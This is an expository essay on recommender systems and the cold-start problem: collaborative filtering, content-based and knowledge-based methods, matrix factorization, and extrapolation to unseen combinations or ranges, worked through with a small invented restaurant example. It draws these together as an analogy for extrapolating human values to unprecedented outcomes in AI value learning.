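# Predicting preferences for options nobody has rated: what recommender systems teach about extending human values to unprecedented outcomes

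## The problem: predicting a preference with no ratings to go on

A recommender system is software that predicts how much a particular person will like an item, such as a film, a song or a restaurant, and recommends the items with the highest predictions. Researchers began to treat this as a separate field in the mid-1990s, and online shops, streaming services and news sites now use such systems widely. Most of the methods learn from people's past reactions, such as the stars they gave a film, the songs they skipped or the products they bought. These methods work poorly when an item is so new that nobody has reacted to it. Engineers call this the cold-start problem and have worked on it for more than twenty years.

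Anyone who wants an AI system to act on human values faces a similar problem, because the system would have to judge outcomes about which nobody has expressed a preference, including outcomes that have never occurred. This task is called value extrapolation, which means extending a person's values, or humanity's, to situations unlike the ones in which those values formed. Recommenders are a good place to study it because people eventually hear the song or eat the dish, and we can then check whether the prediction was right.

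### The ratings table

The recommender's task is usually represented as a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. Each cell holds the person's rating of the item, or is empty if they never rated it. *Recommendation Technologies*, a survey of the field by Adomavicius and Tuzhilin, expresses the same thing as a function u(c, s), the usefulness of item s to person c. If the system knew this function for every pair, it could recommend the item with the highest value in each person's row. In their account, the central problem is that ratings give the function's value for only some pairs, so the system has to extrapolate it "to the whole space".

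Most of that space is empty. GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota, runs a film recommendation site called MovieLens and publishes its ratings. The version generated in October 2023 contains 32,000,204 ratings, from half a star to five stars, that 200,948 people gave to 87,585 films. Pairing every person with every film gives about 17.6 billion cells, and roughly 0.18% of them contain a rating. The share is probably even lower for the whole site, because the published data include only people who had rated at least twenty films and only films with at least one rating or descriptive tag.

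A small invented example shows how to fill a cell. Ana, Ben and Cai differ only in how much they like sweetness and spice, and each taste is a number. Three dishes differ only in whether they are sweet and whether they are spicy. A person's rating of a dish is their taste for sweetness times the dish's sweetness, plus their taste for spice times the dish's spice. Cai's tastes are 3 for sweetness and 2 for spice, and dish C has a 1 for both, so Cai's rating of dish C is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

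| Person | Hidden taste (sweetness, spice) | Dish A (1, 0) | Dish B (0, 1) | Dish C (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cai | (3, 2) | 3 | 2 | 5 |

A recommender has access to some of the ratings and perhaps to the attributes of the dishes, but never to people's tastes. It has to infer those tastes or predict preferences without them.

Real systems use the same arithmetic. *Leveraging Artist Catalogs for Cold-Start Music Recommendation* (Tamm, Meehan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that gives each listener and each track a list of numbers, and scores a pair by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product). The model learns these numbers, called latent factors, from listening records, and nobody labels them "sweetness" or "spice". The restaurant example is also unrealistic because it assumes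 that separate tastes add up. Some people like sugar and like chilli but cannot stand the two together, and for them no sum of separate tastes gives the right rating for dish C.

### Empty cells and empty columns

Suppose Ana and Ben have rated dishes A, B and C, while Cai has tried only A and B. Cai's cell for dish C is empty, but the column has two other ratings in it. Now suppose dish C went on the menu this morning, so nobody has tried it and the whole column is empty. Predicting Cai's rating is much harder in the second case, though the two are easy to confuse because dish C is new to Cai in both.

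The second case is item cold start. Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002), in *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, defined it early on as the need to recommend items "that no one (in our data set) has yet rated". They observed that pure collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's preferences from many people's ratings or behaviour without using descriptions of the items, cannot predict preferences for such items. In the restaurant example, if dish C were a bowl of plain rice, with attributes (0, 0), all three people would rate it 0 instead of 3, 4 and 5, but their ratings of A and B would be the same. Those ratings therefore cannot be used to tell whether C is the rice or the sweet and spicy dish.

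User cold start is the same problem for a new person, who has rated nothing and so has an empty row. We can't tell what a fourth diner likes from descriptions of the dishes, even complete ones. An item or person with ratings in the training data is called warm.

Researchers use "cold" in different senses. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2025) surveys 220 papers and defines nine tasks. Its most useful distinction is between strict cold start, with no interactions at all, and normal cold start, with fewer than some chosen number k. It also covers cases where both the item and the person are new, and where a whole platform opens with no history. *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) uses the looser sense, in which new items or users have a "limited interaction history". A method that does well in the looser sense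 may depend on those few interactions. An outcome that has never happened has none, so the most relevant results are those on strict item cold start.

The strict case, in which nobody has rated the option, is not rare. Deezer, a music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days these make up more than half of the tracks delivered to it (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer keeps the ones it detects out of its recommendations, so it does not have to predict who would enjoy them, but newly released human recordings also start with no listeners.

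Even when nobody has rated an item, ratings of related items can help predict who will like it. Tamm and colleagues point out that most new music tracks come from artists whose earlier songs already have an audience. They call such a track "semi-cold", meaning that no one has heard it but there is plenty of evidence about who likes the artist.

### What each kind of recommender needs to know

The data a recommender uses determines which columns and rows it can fill. Burke's *Hybrid Recommender Systems* distinguishes five techniques by what the system has in advance, what it needs from the person, and how it combines the two. One compares people by personal characteristics instead of ratings. Another asks people how much each feature is worth to them, and Burke treats it as a special case of the knowledge-based technique. Without these two, there are three main families.

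| Family | Data in advance | Data from the person | How it predicts | Item nobody has rated | Person with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Other people's ratings | Past ratings | Finds people with similar ratings and extrapolates from what they gave the item | No | No |
| Content-based recommendation | Attributes of the items | Past ratings | Learns which attributes go with this person's high ratings | Yes | No |
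| Knowledge-based recommendation | Attributes of the items, and knowledge of which needs they meet | Stated requirements | Matches items to requirements by explicit rules or similarity measures | Yes | Yes |

Collaborative filtering needs Ana's and Ben's ratings of dish C to predict Cai's, so it can't make a prediction until they have eaten it. A content-based method uses only Cai's own ratings and the attributes of the dishes. It infers a taste of (3, 2) from Cai's 3 for the sweet dish and 2 for the spicy one, then predicts a 5 for dish C on the morning it appears. A knowledge-based system asks Cai what kind of meal would suit tonight. If Cai answers "something sweet with some heat", it returns dish C without using anyone's ratings.

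Content-based methods have a cold-start problem with new people but not with new items. They need some past ratings from a person before they can learn that person's tastes, but they can handle a new item as soon as someone has described it. Burke lists the two difficulties separately, though summaries of the field sometimes mark content-based methods, along with collaborative filtering, as simply having a cold-start problem. For unprecedented outcomes, the item side is the important one, because the outcome is new but the people already have long records of choices.

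Collaborative filtering does poorly in the table, but its great advantage is that it needs no description of the items. In Burke's example, listeners who enjoy free jazz may also enjoy avant-garde classical music, and a collaborative system can learn this from their ratings even though the two kinds of music share no performers, instruments or repertoire. A content-based system has only the attributes that somebody recorded. Adomavicius and Tuzhilin note that it can't distinguish two articles with the same keywords, even if one is well written and the other is not. They add that a person with no experience of Greek food would never be recommended even the best Greek restaurant in town. Similarly, if Cai has only tried dish A, the record contains no information about spice, so any prediction for dish C is half guesswork.

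The two "yes" entries for knowledge-based systems also depend on someone having already written down which items serve which needs. That work lets the systems make recommendations without waiting for ratings. Burke's restaurant recommender, Entree, which began as a guide for people attending the 1996 Democratic National Convention in Chicago, can meet a request for a romantic dinner because its designers linked romance to a place that is "quiet with an ocean view".

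Commercial services combine the families. In an account updated in March 2026, Spotify says its recommendations draw on the listener's own activity, which it considers the most important input, along with details such as age and language, other users' general tastes, and content characteristics such as genre and release date.

### The same gap in human values

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that find out what people value, mostly by inferring it from what they do. One well-known difficulty is that many different values fit the same behaviour. A shopper who takes a can of anchovies off the shelf may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have mistaken the can. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2023) argues that much of the problem would remain even if an AI could interpret every action correctly, because people care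 about many outcomes on which they never show any attitude. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, for example, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one.

The paper defines a value as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore have values about things they have never thought of. All of a person's values together make up a function V. Speech and behaviour can communicate only a subset of it, S, from which the AI forms its own estimate, V′. The estimate can agree with V everywhere on S and still be wrong about any outcome outside S. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of correctly estimating the values outside S the value generalization problem. It closely resembles the problem that Adomavicius and Tuzhilin put at the centre of recommendation, where ratings also specify a function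 on only part of its domain and the system has to estimate the rest.

If people valued things purely in proportion to pleasure and pain, filling in the rest would be fairly easy. Human values look much messier than that. De Font-Reaulx's list of examples includes burgers, freedom of speech, a goal for Liverpool and the survival of the tiger, with no obvious common denominator. (The paper goes on to argue that the mess is largely on the surface, and that an AI could infer unseen values from the more basic ones they serve.)

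De Font-Reaulx grants that statistics can predict people's preferences for unfamiliar options in some domains. Spotify successfully predicts what listeners will think of bands they have never encountered, using population-level data and correlations with the music they have already played. The paper also points to research on predicting the preferences of incapacitated patients. But it gives two reasons to doubt that the approach extends to everything people care about. First, statistical methods need a lot of data, and although high earners may be more likely to prefer opera to country music, many choices arise in circumstances so personal that the rest of the population is not a reliable guide. Second, if an outcome has never occurred before, a statistical approach will "necessarily be inadequate, because there will be no precedents to generalize from".

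On this view, the method fails where the stakes are highest. An AI that only picks the next song needs an accurate picture of a narrow set of outcomes, but a superhuman AI could bring about a far wider range, including far-fetched catastrophes, which have the least precedent.

The objection from context is a matter of degree, but the objection from precedent is that prediction is impossible, and the Spotify comparison is weaker support for that than it first seems. In a table of ratings, a band that is new to one listener but familiar to a million others is an empty cell in a well-filled column, while an unprecedented outcome is an empty column. Recommenders face empty columns too, and they can fill them using descriptions of the item, which is no less statistical than counting other people's plays. The content-based method, for example, predicted Cai's 5 for a dish nobody had eaten.

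It did so in a restaurant designed to make the method succeed, where two attributes describe every dish completely and preferences for them add up. Even so, the example shows that whether the claim holds depends on what counts as a "precedent". The claim is too strong if only earlier reactions to the very same outcome count. If reactions to anything with the same attributes count, the claim covers only outcomes whose attributes are themselves new, or for which the old concepts no longer work (a failure known as model splintering), and there it may well be right. Experiments are needed to find out how far prediction can extend before it reaches such outcomes, and how accurate it is up to that point.

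## Judging how new an option is

How well a system can predict a preference for a new option depends on what is new about it. An empty column is harder to fill than an empty cell, but some columns are much harder than others. The five cases below are roughly in order of difficulty.

| | What is new | Example | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pairing: person and item both have ratings, but have not met | Ana and Ben have tried dish D, Cai has not | The same few tastes explain everyone's ratings |
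| 2 | The combination: each attribute value is familiar, but not together with the others | The first dish that is both sweet and spicy | A rule for how attributes combine |
| 3 | The value: an attribute lies outside the observed range | A dish twice as spicy as any before it | The shape of people's preferences beyond the range |
| 4 | The attribute: it has never varied | The first cold dish, after a menu of hot ones | An effect on which there are no data |
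| 5 | The description: the attributes lose their meaning | A pill that leaves people feeling they have eaten well | That the old attributes still capture what people care about |

The same dish can fall under different cases, depending on the records. Suppose dish D has sweetness 1 and spice 2. If Ana and Ben have tried it, only its pairing with Cai is new. If nobody has tried it and we have only the menu's description, its spice is out of range, because dishes A, B and C all had a spice of 0 or 1. For a diner who has eaten only mild food, spice is an attribute that has never varied.

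An outcome that has never occurred could be any of the five kinds except a new pairing, which requires that someone has already reacted to the outcome. A catastrophe made up of familiar harms is a new combination. If it is also larger than any on record, it is out of range too.

### Completing a block of ratings

Suppose Ana and Ben have rated dish D but Cai has not.

| Person | Dish A | Dish B | Dish D |
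|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ben | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Cai | 3 | 2 | ? |

Let s be the dish's hidden sweetness and p its spice. Ana's tastes are (2, 1) and she rates the dish 4, so 2s + p = 4. Ben's tastes are (1, 3) and he rates it 7, so s + 3p = 7. The only solution is s = 1 and p = 2. Cai's tastes are (3, 2), so Cai's rating must be 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7.

A recommender can get the same answer from the ratings alone. Ana's rating of D equals her rating of A plus twice her rating of B (2 + 2 × 1 = 4), and the same formula works for Ben (1 + 2 × 3 = 7). No other weighted sum of the ratings of A and B fits them both. For Cai, the formula gives 3 + 2 × 2 = 7.

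If only Ana has rated the dish, we know only that p = 4 − 2s. Cai's rating is then 3s + 2(4 − 2s) = 8 − s, which could be 8, 7 or 6 depending on the unknown sweetness. We need two ratings to work out two hidden attributes, and the two raters must weigh those attributes in different proportions. If Ben's tastes were (4, 2), double Ana's, his rating of D would always be double hers and would add no information.

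Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, worked out in general when this kind of completion succeeds. They sort the people into two groups and the items into two groups, which divides the table into four blocks. The training data cover three blocks, and the task is to fill the fourth, which holds the second group of people's ratings of the second group of items. In the restaurant example, the top-left block is Ana and Ben's ratings of A and B, and the missing block is a single cell, Cai's rating of D.

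Their main assumption is that the expected rating is bilinear, meaning it is a dot product, as in the restaurant example. If that were enough by itself, one cell would determine a whole table, so they also need every feature that matters in the missing block to appear in the top-left block, among both its people and its items.

This condition can easily fail without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose Cai enjoys mild spice but can't stand very hot food, and would give dish D a 3. This aversion amounts to a third taste, which Ana and Ben lack and dishes A and B don't trigger. Every filled cell in the table stays the same, so the calculation still gives 7.

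Simchowitz and colleagues prove the point with an even simpler example, in which every observed rating is 1. If the second group of people has an extra taste of strength γ, and the second group of items has a matching attribute of the same strength, the missing ratings are all 1 + γ². When γ = 2, a model that predicts 1 everywhere fits the observed ratings perfectly, but every missing rating is 5, so it is wrong by 4 on each of them.

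A model can also make the opposite mistake. If the true ratings are all 1 but the model allows two hidden factors, it can fit the three observed blocks perfectly and still predict 2 in the fourth. To prevent this, the paper trains a model with more factors than necessary, discards those that carry too little weight in the top-left block, and trains again. Here this procedure drops the spare factor and correctly predicts 1. It would also predict 1 if the true answer were 5, because the observed ratings would be the same, and no other procedure could distinguish the two cases.

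Real tables usually have a few strong factors and many weak ones. Earlier theory for this pattern of missing data assumed a fixed number of factors or a sharp drop after the strong ones, but the two-stage procedure also works when the decline is gradual. Given enough data and factors, its error can approach zero as long as the weight of the i-th factor falls at least as fast as 1/i^(1+a) for some a above zero. The corresponding proof for ordinary one-stage training needs a above 3. The two-stage guarantee also weakens when a feature is faint in the top-left block and strong in the missing one, so a prediction is poorly supported if it depends on a taste that barely shows among the existing raters.

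### Combinations nobody has tried

An item can be new even though all its attributes are familiar. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines this formally for images. Under its definition, a small blue cube is a new combination if the training pictures include no small blue cubes, even if they show many small things, blue things and cubes. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, so an item with many attributes is likely to be new in this sense.

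If the attributes' contributions add up, a few combinations are enough to predict the rest. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves a result of this kind for models that represent an image as a sum of separate parts, one for each attribute value. With two attributes of ten values each, seeing every value in two combinations is enough to classify the other 80 of the 100 combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) points out that the separate parts are not fully determined, since a constant can move from one attribute to the other. This doesn't affect predictions, because they depend only on the totals, which stay the same.

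Features often don't contribute additively to a rating. The diner who likes sugar and chilli only separately might rate a dish s + p − 5sp, where s is its sweetness and p its spiciness. This equals s + p whenever s or p is zero, so average ratings of dishes that are only sweet or only spicy can't show whether the diner will enjoy a dish that is both.

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, found a way around this for some kinds of interaction. Their method, DExtrI, learns from data in which only one factor varied at a time, such as patients' cells treated with single drugs, and predicts what happens when several vary together. Its model of a response Y is

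Y = Σ f_j(X_j) + Σ g_k(β_k·X + h_k(ε)).

Each f_j is the separate contribution of one attribute. Each g_k is an interaction that depends on a weighted sum of several attributes. ε is random noise that represents everything the attributes leave out. Most statistical models add noise at the end, but this one puts it inside the interaction function, which makes the method possible.

An invented example shows why. Suppose many people score a plain dish, and the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile of their scores are 0.5, 1 and 2. With sugar the three figures become 1, 2 and 4, and with chilli they become 1.5, 3 and 6. Sugar has doubled all three figures and the spread between them, and chilli has tripled them. Under this model, the two effects multiply, so the median for a dish with both should be 6. Suppose instead that sugar had raised all three figures by 1 and chilli had raised them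 by 2. The medians with each ingredient would be the same as before, but neither ingredient would have changed the spread. That suggests the effects add, so the predicted median for a dish with both would be 4. The evidence about how the effects combine is in the spread of the scores, which a method that fits only averages ignores.

The proof needs a fairly long list of assumptions:

- The total interaction always rises with ε, and the noise can push each interaction's input arbitrarily far in both directions.
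- All the functions are smooth in a strong sense (analytic), and each g_k is built from exponentials and polynomials without being a polynomial itself.
- Every interaction involves at least two attributes, and no two interactions involve the same set.
- The noise enters different interactions in different ways, which grow at different rates.

Under these assumptions, Šola and colleagues show that one-factor data determine the full distribution of responses for every combination within the observed ranges. Outside those ranges, the data still determine the interaction part up to a constant, because the noise already makes its input take every value, but they don't determine the separate contributions f_j. The theorem therefore covers a sweet and spicy dish if people have tried each level of sweetness and spice separately, but not a dish hotter than any they have tried.

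Some of the restrictions are unavoidable. The paper constructs two models from the same cubic and quadratic functions. The models agree on all one-factor data, including the noise, but their predictions differ by 12 when the first two factors are both set to 1. A bare product such as sp is also a polynomial, so the theorem doesn't cover the sugar-and-chilli diner above. Ratings raise a further difficulty, because their spread can grow for reasons unrelated to any interaction. If people disagree more about chilli than about sugar, the method may infer an interaction that isn't there.

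The experiments compared DExtrI with an additive neural network (which has no interactions), an ordinary neural network, and Engression, an earlier method that also puts noise inside the function but isn't designed for new combinations. Two of the tests used drug screens, where the models trained on single drugs and predicted the effect of combinations on cancer cells. In eight others, the models predicted the error rate of a small neural network when all five of its training settings change at once. They trained on only 39 of the 30,000 configurations in the full grid, each differing from a baseline in at most one setting. The table gives the squared error on unseen combinations for both drug screens and two of the eight settings tasks, on a scale where 1 is the variance of the training responses.

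| Test | DExtrI | Additive network | Engression | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merck drug screen (38 drugs) | 1.05 | 1.68 | 1.48 | 2.52 |
| ALMANAC drug screen (101 drugs) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Settings task "credit_g" | 1.66 | 2.26 | 2.10 | 4.08 |
| Settings task "blood_transfusion" | 3.38 | 3.12 | 1.83 | 2.65 |

DExtrI had the lowest error on the Merck screen and on seven of the eight settings tasks, though one of those was nearly a tie. Even so, an error of about 1 is large. The additive network did best on ALMANAC, as expected if most of those drug effects roughly add up. Šola and colleagues attribute the failure on "blood_transfusion" to an unusually flat response, which left little interaction to model.

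Their simulations with 40 attributes suggest that most of the benefit comes from assuming that each attribute contributes separately. In one simulation, the ordinary network had an error of 7,180, the additive network 47.6 and DExtrI 41.0. Across all six, modelling interactions reduced the additive network's error by between 1% and 23%, with the smallest gains on polynomial interactions. For new combinations of familiar attributes, the additive assumption is therefore a good first guess, and much better than using a flexible model without it.

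### Values outside the observed range

Suppose nobody has tried dish D, which the menu lists as (1, 2). We know Cai gives 3 points for a sweetness of 1. For spice, we have observations only at 0 and 1, and at least two curves fit those observations.

| Spice p | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points if Cai likes more spice the better: 2p | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Points if Cai likes moderate spice best: 4p − 2p² | 0 | 2 | 0 |

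The straight line predicts a rating of 7 for dish D, and the other curve predicts 3. More ratings between 0 and 1 would rule out one of these two, but another curve could still follow the line exactly up to 1 and turn down afterwards. To predict the rating at 2, we have to assume something about the curve's shape beyond 1.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) sorts the possible assumptions into three kinds. We can assume a formula, such as a straight line, that holds everywhere. We can assume a general property, for example that the curve keeps rising or repeats itself. Or we can rely on a known mechanism, as engineers do when they use a gravitational constant measured on Earth to plan a rocket launch.

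Their own proposal is a mild assumption of the second kind, that the curve never rises or falls more steeply outside the observed range than inside it. This gives a band instead of a single prediction. The upper limit at a new point is the value at an observed point plus the highest observed slope times the distance between them. The lower limit uses the lowest slope instead. Each observed point gives its own pair of limits, and we keep the tightest upper and lower ones. The band has no width where there are plenty of data and widens further away, so its width can score how new an option is.

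Data on real tastes show how this can go wrong. In *Sweet-taste liking is associated with preference for less risky and immediate rewards* (2026), Davidovich, Shestakova and colleagues had 49 people taste sugar solutions of five strengths and rate them from −100 to +100. They classed the 12 who preferred the strongest solution as sweet-likers and the other 37 as sweet-dislikers.

| Sugar (moles per litre) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
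|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet-likers, mean liking | −3 | 0 | 21 | 40 | 55 |
| Sweet-dislikers, mean liking | 14 | 17 | 14 | 4 | −30 |

At 0.21 the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, and at 0.83 they were 85 points apart. Some of that gap arises because the researchers sorted people by their favourite solution. Suppose we had only the ratings for the three weakest solutions, joined the group means with straight lines, and applied the rule about slopes. For the sweet-likers, the band at 0.83 starts at 52 and extends past the top of the scale, so the true mean of 55 is just inside it. For the sweet-dislikers, the band runs from about 1 to 51, but the true mean is −30, well below it, because their liking fell much more steeply at high concentrations than anywhere in the lower range.

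The shape of the curve also differs from person to person. Iatridi, Armitage and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle*, gave sugar solutions to 274 adults in Britain and the United States. Liking rose with sweetness in some people, fell in others, and was highest at a moderate sweetness in a third group. A single formula for how sugar affects liking would therefore extrapolate incorrectly for some of them.

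*Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that an out-of-range value can sometimes be treated as a new combination of a familiar starting point and a familiar step. Suppose some quantity doubles with each unit of an attribute, and we have seen values of the attribute up to 5. We can treat 6 as a start of 4 plus a step of 2. The data include a start of 3 with a step of 1 (giving 16), a start of 3 with a step of 2 (32), and a start of 4 with a step of 1 (32). These fill three cells of a two-by-two table, and completing it gives the correct value, 32 × 32 / 16 = 64. The method still assumes that steps have the same kind of effect beyond the range as within it, so like the other methods it fails for someone whose liking turns sharply downwards just past the last observation.

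Ratings provide even less information about an attribute that has never varied. If every dish so far was hot, the effect of temperature is indistinguishable from a constant added to every rating, and there is no observed slope from which to draw a band. None of these calculations is possible for the pill, because its sweetness and spice have no clear values.

### Which assumptions the data can test

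Some of the sorting can be done without ratings, because the descriptions of past items show whether a combination has occurred before, whether a value lies within the observed range, and whether an attribute has ever varied. With many attributes, the edge of the observed region is harder to locate. One advantage of Pfister and Bühlmann's band is that it widens without anyone having to locate that edge first.

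We can also test the rule for combining attributes wherever some combinations have ratings. For example, an additive rule predicts that Cai will give dish C a 5. The rule is wrong if Cai gives it a 1, but a 5 is only one passed test, and the next pair of attributes may still clash. Similarly, we can test whether a small number of tastes explains the ratings in a well-filled block by hiding some of them and predicting them from the rest.

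No test on existing data can confirm that the missing block contains no new taste, or that a curve keeps its shape past the last observation. Nor can such a test settle some choices inside a model. When Šola and colleagues varied the number of interaction functions in their simulations, the error on new combinations was sometimes lowest at an intermediate number, but the training errors didn't show which number that was. Their software also doesn't enforce all the conditions of their theorem, and they leave open how well the method works when those conditions are only approximately met.

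One spoonful of something very hot would show whether to expect a 7 or a 3 from Cai, which no amount of data on milder food could show. But nobody can sample an outcome that has never happened.

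## Predicting from other people's ratings

The earliest recommender systems predicted missing ratings by comparing people. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994) built one called *GroupLens* for Usenet, a network of online discussion groups that carried far more articles than anyone could read. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the system predicted how much someone would like an article from the ratings given to it by people who had agreed with them before. Engineers call this a neighbour method.

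### Comparing people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai have all rated dishes A, B and C. Ana has also rated dish D a 4, and Ben has rated it a 7. To predict Cai's rating of D, we first measure how closely Cai's past ratings follow Ana's and Ben's. The correlation coefficient does this on a scale from −1 (two people's ratings move in opposite directions) to 1 (their ratings rise and fall together). Cai's correlation is 0.98 with Ana and 0.5 with Ben.

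Next we work out how much more than usual Ana and Ben liked D. Ana's average for the first three dishes is 2, so her 4 is 2 points above it. Ben's average is 2.67, so his 7 is 4.33 points above. The average of these two figures, weighted by the correlations, is (0.98 × 2 + 0.5 × 4.33) / (0.98 + 0.5) = 2.79. Adding this to Cai's own average of 3.33 gives a prediction of 6.1. The true answer is 7, so the prediction is fairly good for a method that uses no information about sweetness or spice.

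People who agree about one kind of thing may not agree about another. Resnick and colleagues expected that two people could agree about technical articles but not jokes, so their system kept a separate table of ratings for each discussion group.

We can also compare items. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) gives the example of predicting someone's rating of *Saving Private Ryan*. The system finds films that people tend to rate similarly to it, which might include other war films or other films by Spielberg, and bases its prediction on that person's ratings of those films.

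Comparing items doesn't help with an item that nobody has rated, because similarity is computed from ratings. The Usenet system made no prediction for an article that nobody had read.

### Matrix factorization

Matrix factorization looks for the hidden tastes that explain the whole table. Each person u gets a list of numbers p_u, each item i gets a list q_i, and the predicted rating is their dot product, as in the restaurant. Koren and colleagues say that 20 to 100 numbers per list is typical. The system chooses all the lists together to make this total as small as possible:

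Σ [ (r_ui − q_i·p_u)² + λ(|q_i|² + |p_u|²) ]

The sum runs over the observed ratings r_ui. The first part is the squared error of each prediction, and the second penalizes large factors, where |q_i|² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in q_i. This limits spare factors, which can make new predictions worse. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and engineers usually choose it by hiding some ratings and checking which value gives the best predictions for them.

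One way to minimise the total is stochastic gradient descent, which goes through the ratings one at a time and adjusts the lists a little to reduce each error. Suppose the current guess for dish D's factors is (1, 1). Ana's tastes are (2, 1), so the predicted rating is 3, but she gave D a 4, so the error is 1. The update adds the error times Ana's tastes times a small step size, here 0.1, which moves D to (1.2, 1.1). The predicted rating for Ben is now 4.5, but he gave D a 7, and his update moves D to (1.45, 1.85). If we hold people's tastes fixed and ignore the penalty, further passes bring D to its true attributes, (1, 2). In practice the system adjusts people's tastes at the same time.

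The other common method is alternating least squares. The system holds the people's lists fixed and solves for the best item lists, which is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. It then holds the items' lists fixed, solves for the people's, and repeats both steps until the total stops falling.

This can work with few ratings because a table governed by a few tastes contains relatively little information. A table of 1,000 people and 1,000 items has a million cells, but if ten tastes explain it, 19,900 numbers determine all of them. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, proved that a surprisingly small random sample of cells is enough to recover most tables of this kind exactly. Their theorem requires the patterns to be spread over many people and items. If a table is all zeros except for one cell, a random sample of 90% of the cells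 will miss that cell one time in ten, and the sample will then contain only zeros. One diner's violent reaction to one dish is therefore very hard to predict from other people's ratings.

The best-known test of these methods was a contest that Netflix announced in 2006. It released more than 100 million ratings and offered $1 million for a 10% improvement on its own system. The contest measured error as root-mean-square error in stars, which gives large mistakes extra weight. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), predicting each film's average rating for everyone gives an error of 1.054. Netflix's own system scored 0.951. *Bayesian Probabilistic Matrix Factorization using Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Salakhutdinov and Mnih, 2008) reached 0.895 with 300 factors. That is only about 15% better than the film averages, so a large part of the value of other people's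 ratings is in showing which films are generally better liked.

The rest comes from patterns of taste, including some that nobody had thought to record. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, the strongest factor had crude comedies and horror films at one end and serious films with strong female leads at the other. The second factor separated quirky independent films from formulaic mainstream ones. The researchers wrote these descriptions after seeing where the films fell on each factor. The two factors put *Annie Hall* next to *Citizen Kane*. Few people would have grouped those films together from a description, though both are highly regarded classics.

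### Why an unrated item gets only an average

Salakhutdinov and Mnih, in *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization*, use nearly the same objective, but their penalty applies once to every person and every item, rated or not:

E = ½ Σ_observed (r_ui − q_i·p_u)² + ½λ_P Σ_u |p_u|² + ½λ_Q Σ_i |q_i|²

Suppose nobody has rated dish D. The error sum then has no term for it, so q_D appears only in the penalty ½λ_Q|q_D|², which is smallest when every number in q_D is zero. Training therefore gives dish D the factors (0, 0), and its predicted rating is 0 for everyone.

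Koren and colleagues' formula applies the penalty only where there is an observed rating, so q_D doesn't appear in the formula. Gradient descent therefore never updates q_D, which keeps its starting values. The predictions computed from those values differ from person to person and look like real ones, but they contain no information about the dish.

Most practical systems avoid predicting 0 by modelling averages separately. Koren and colleagues add three numbers to the dot product: the overall average rating, an offset for the item and an offset for the person. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* gets 0.5 more than average and Joe gives 0.3 less, so the estimate before considering Joe's particular tastes is 3.9. An unrated item has no offset, for the same reason that it has no factors, so its predicted rating is the overall average plus the person's offset, which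 is roughly that person's average rating.

| Person | Prediction for any unrated dish | True rating of dish D (1, 2) | True rating of plain rice (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.00 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 2.67 | 7 | 0 |
| Cai | 3.33 | 7 | 0 |

Each person's prediction is the same for both dishes because, as in the earlier example with rice, nothing in the ratings distinguishes the dishes. The ratings show only which diners are easy to please. This is somewhat useful, since Schein and colleagues note that recommending a film first to people who generally give high ratings does better than chance at predicting who will like it. Popularity doesn't help in choosing between new items either, because nobody has chosen any of them yet.

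A better algorithm would not solve this. Candès and Recht consider the simplest table, in which each rating is one number for the person times one number for the item. If a row or column has no observations, its number could be anything without changing the observed ratings, so nobody could recover it "by any method whatsoever". Bayesian matrix factorization represents this ignorance more accurately, because it keeps a range of possible factors for each film instead of a single best guess. But every unrated film gets the same range, which is the spread of factors across films in general.

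### New people and new items

Suppose a fourth diner, Dee, gives dish A a 1 and dish B a 2. Dish A is purely sweet and dish B purely spicy, so Dee's tastes must be (1, 2), and the prediction for dish C is 1 + 2 = 3. Two ratings are enough to describe Dee's tastes in the same terms as the existing diners', and the system can now predict Dee's rating of every dish with known factors. A penalty with λ = 0.1 shrinks the tastes slightly, to (0.91, 1.82), and lowers the prediction to 2.7.

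If Dee had rated only dish A, the penalty would have set Dee's taste for spice to zero, just as it did with the factors of dish D. If Dee had rated nothing, the system could still recommend dish C based on the dishes' average ratings of 2, 2 and 4. The system can therefore give a new person a usable ranking of familiar items, but it can't rank items that nobody has rated.

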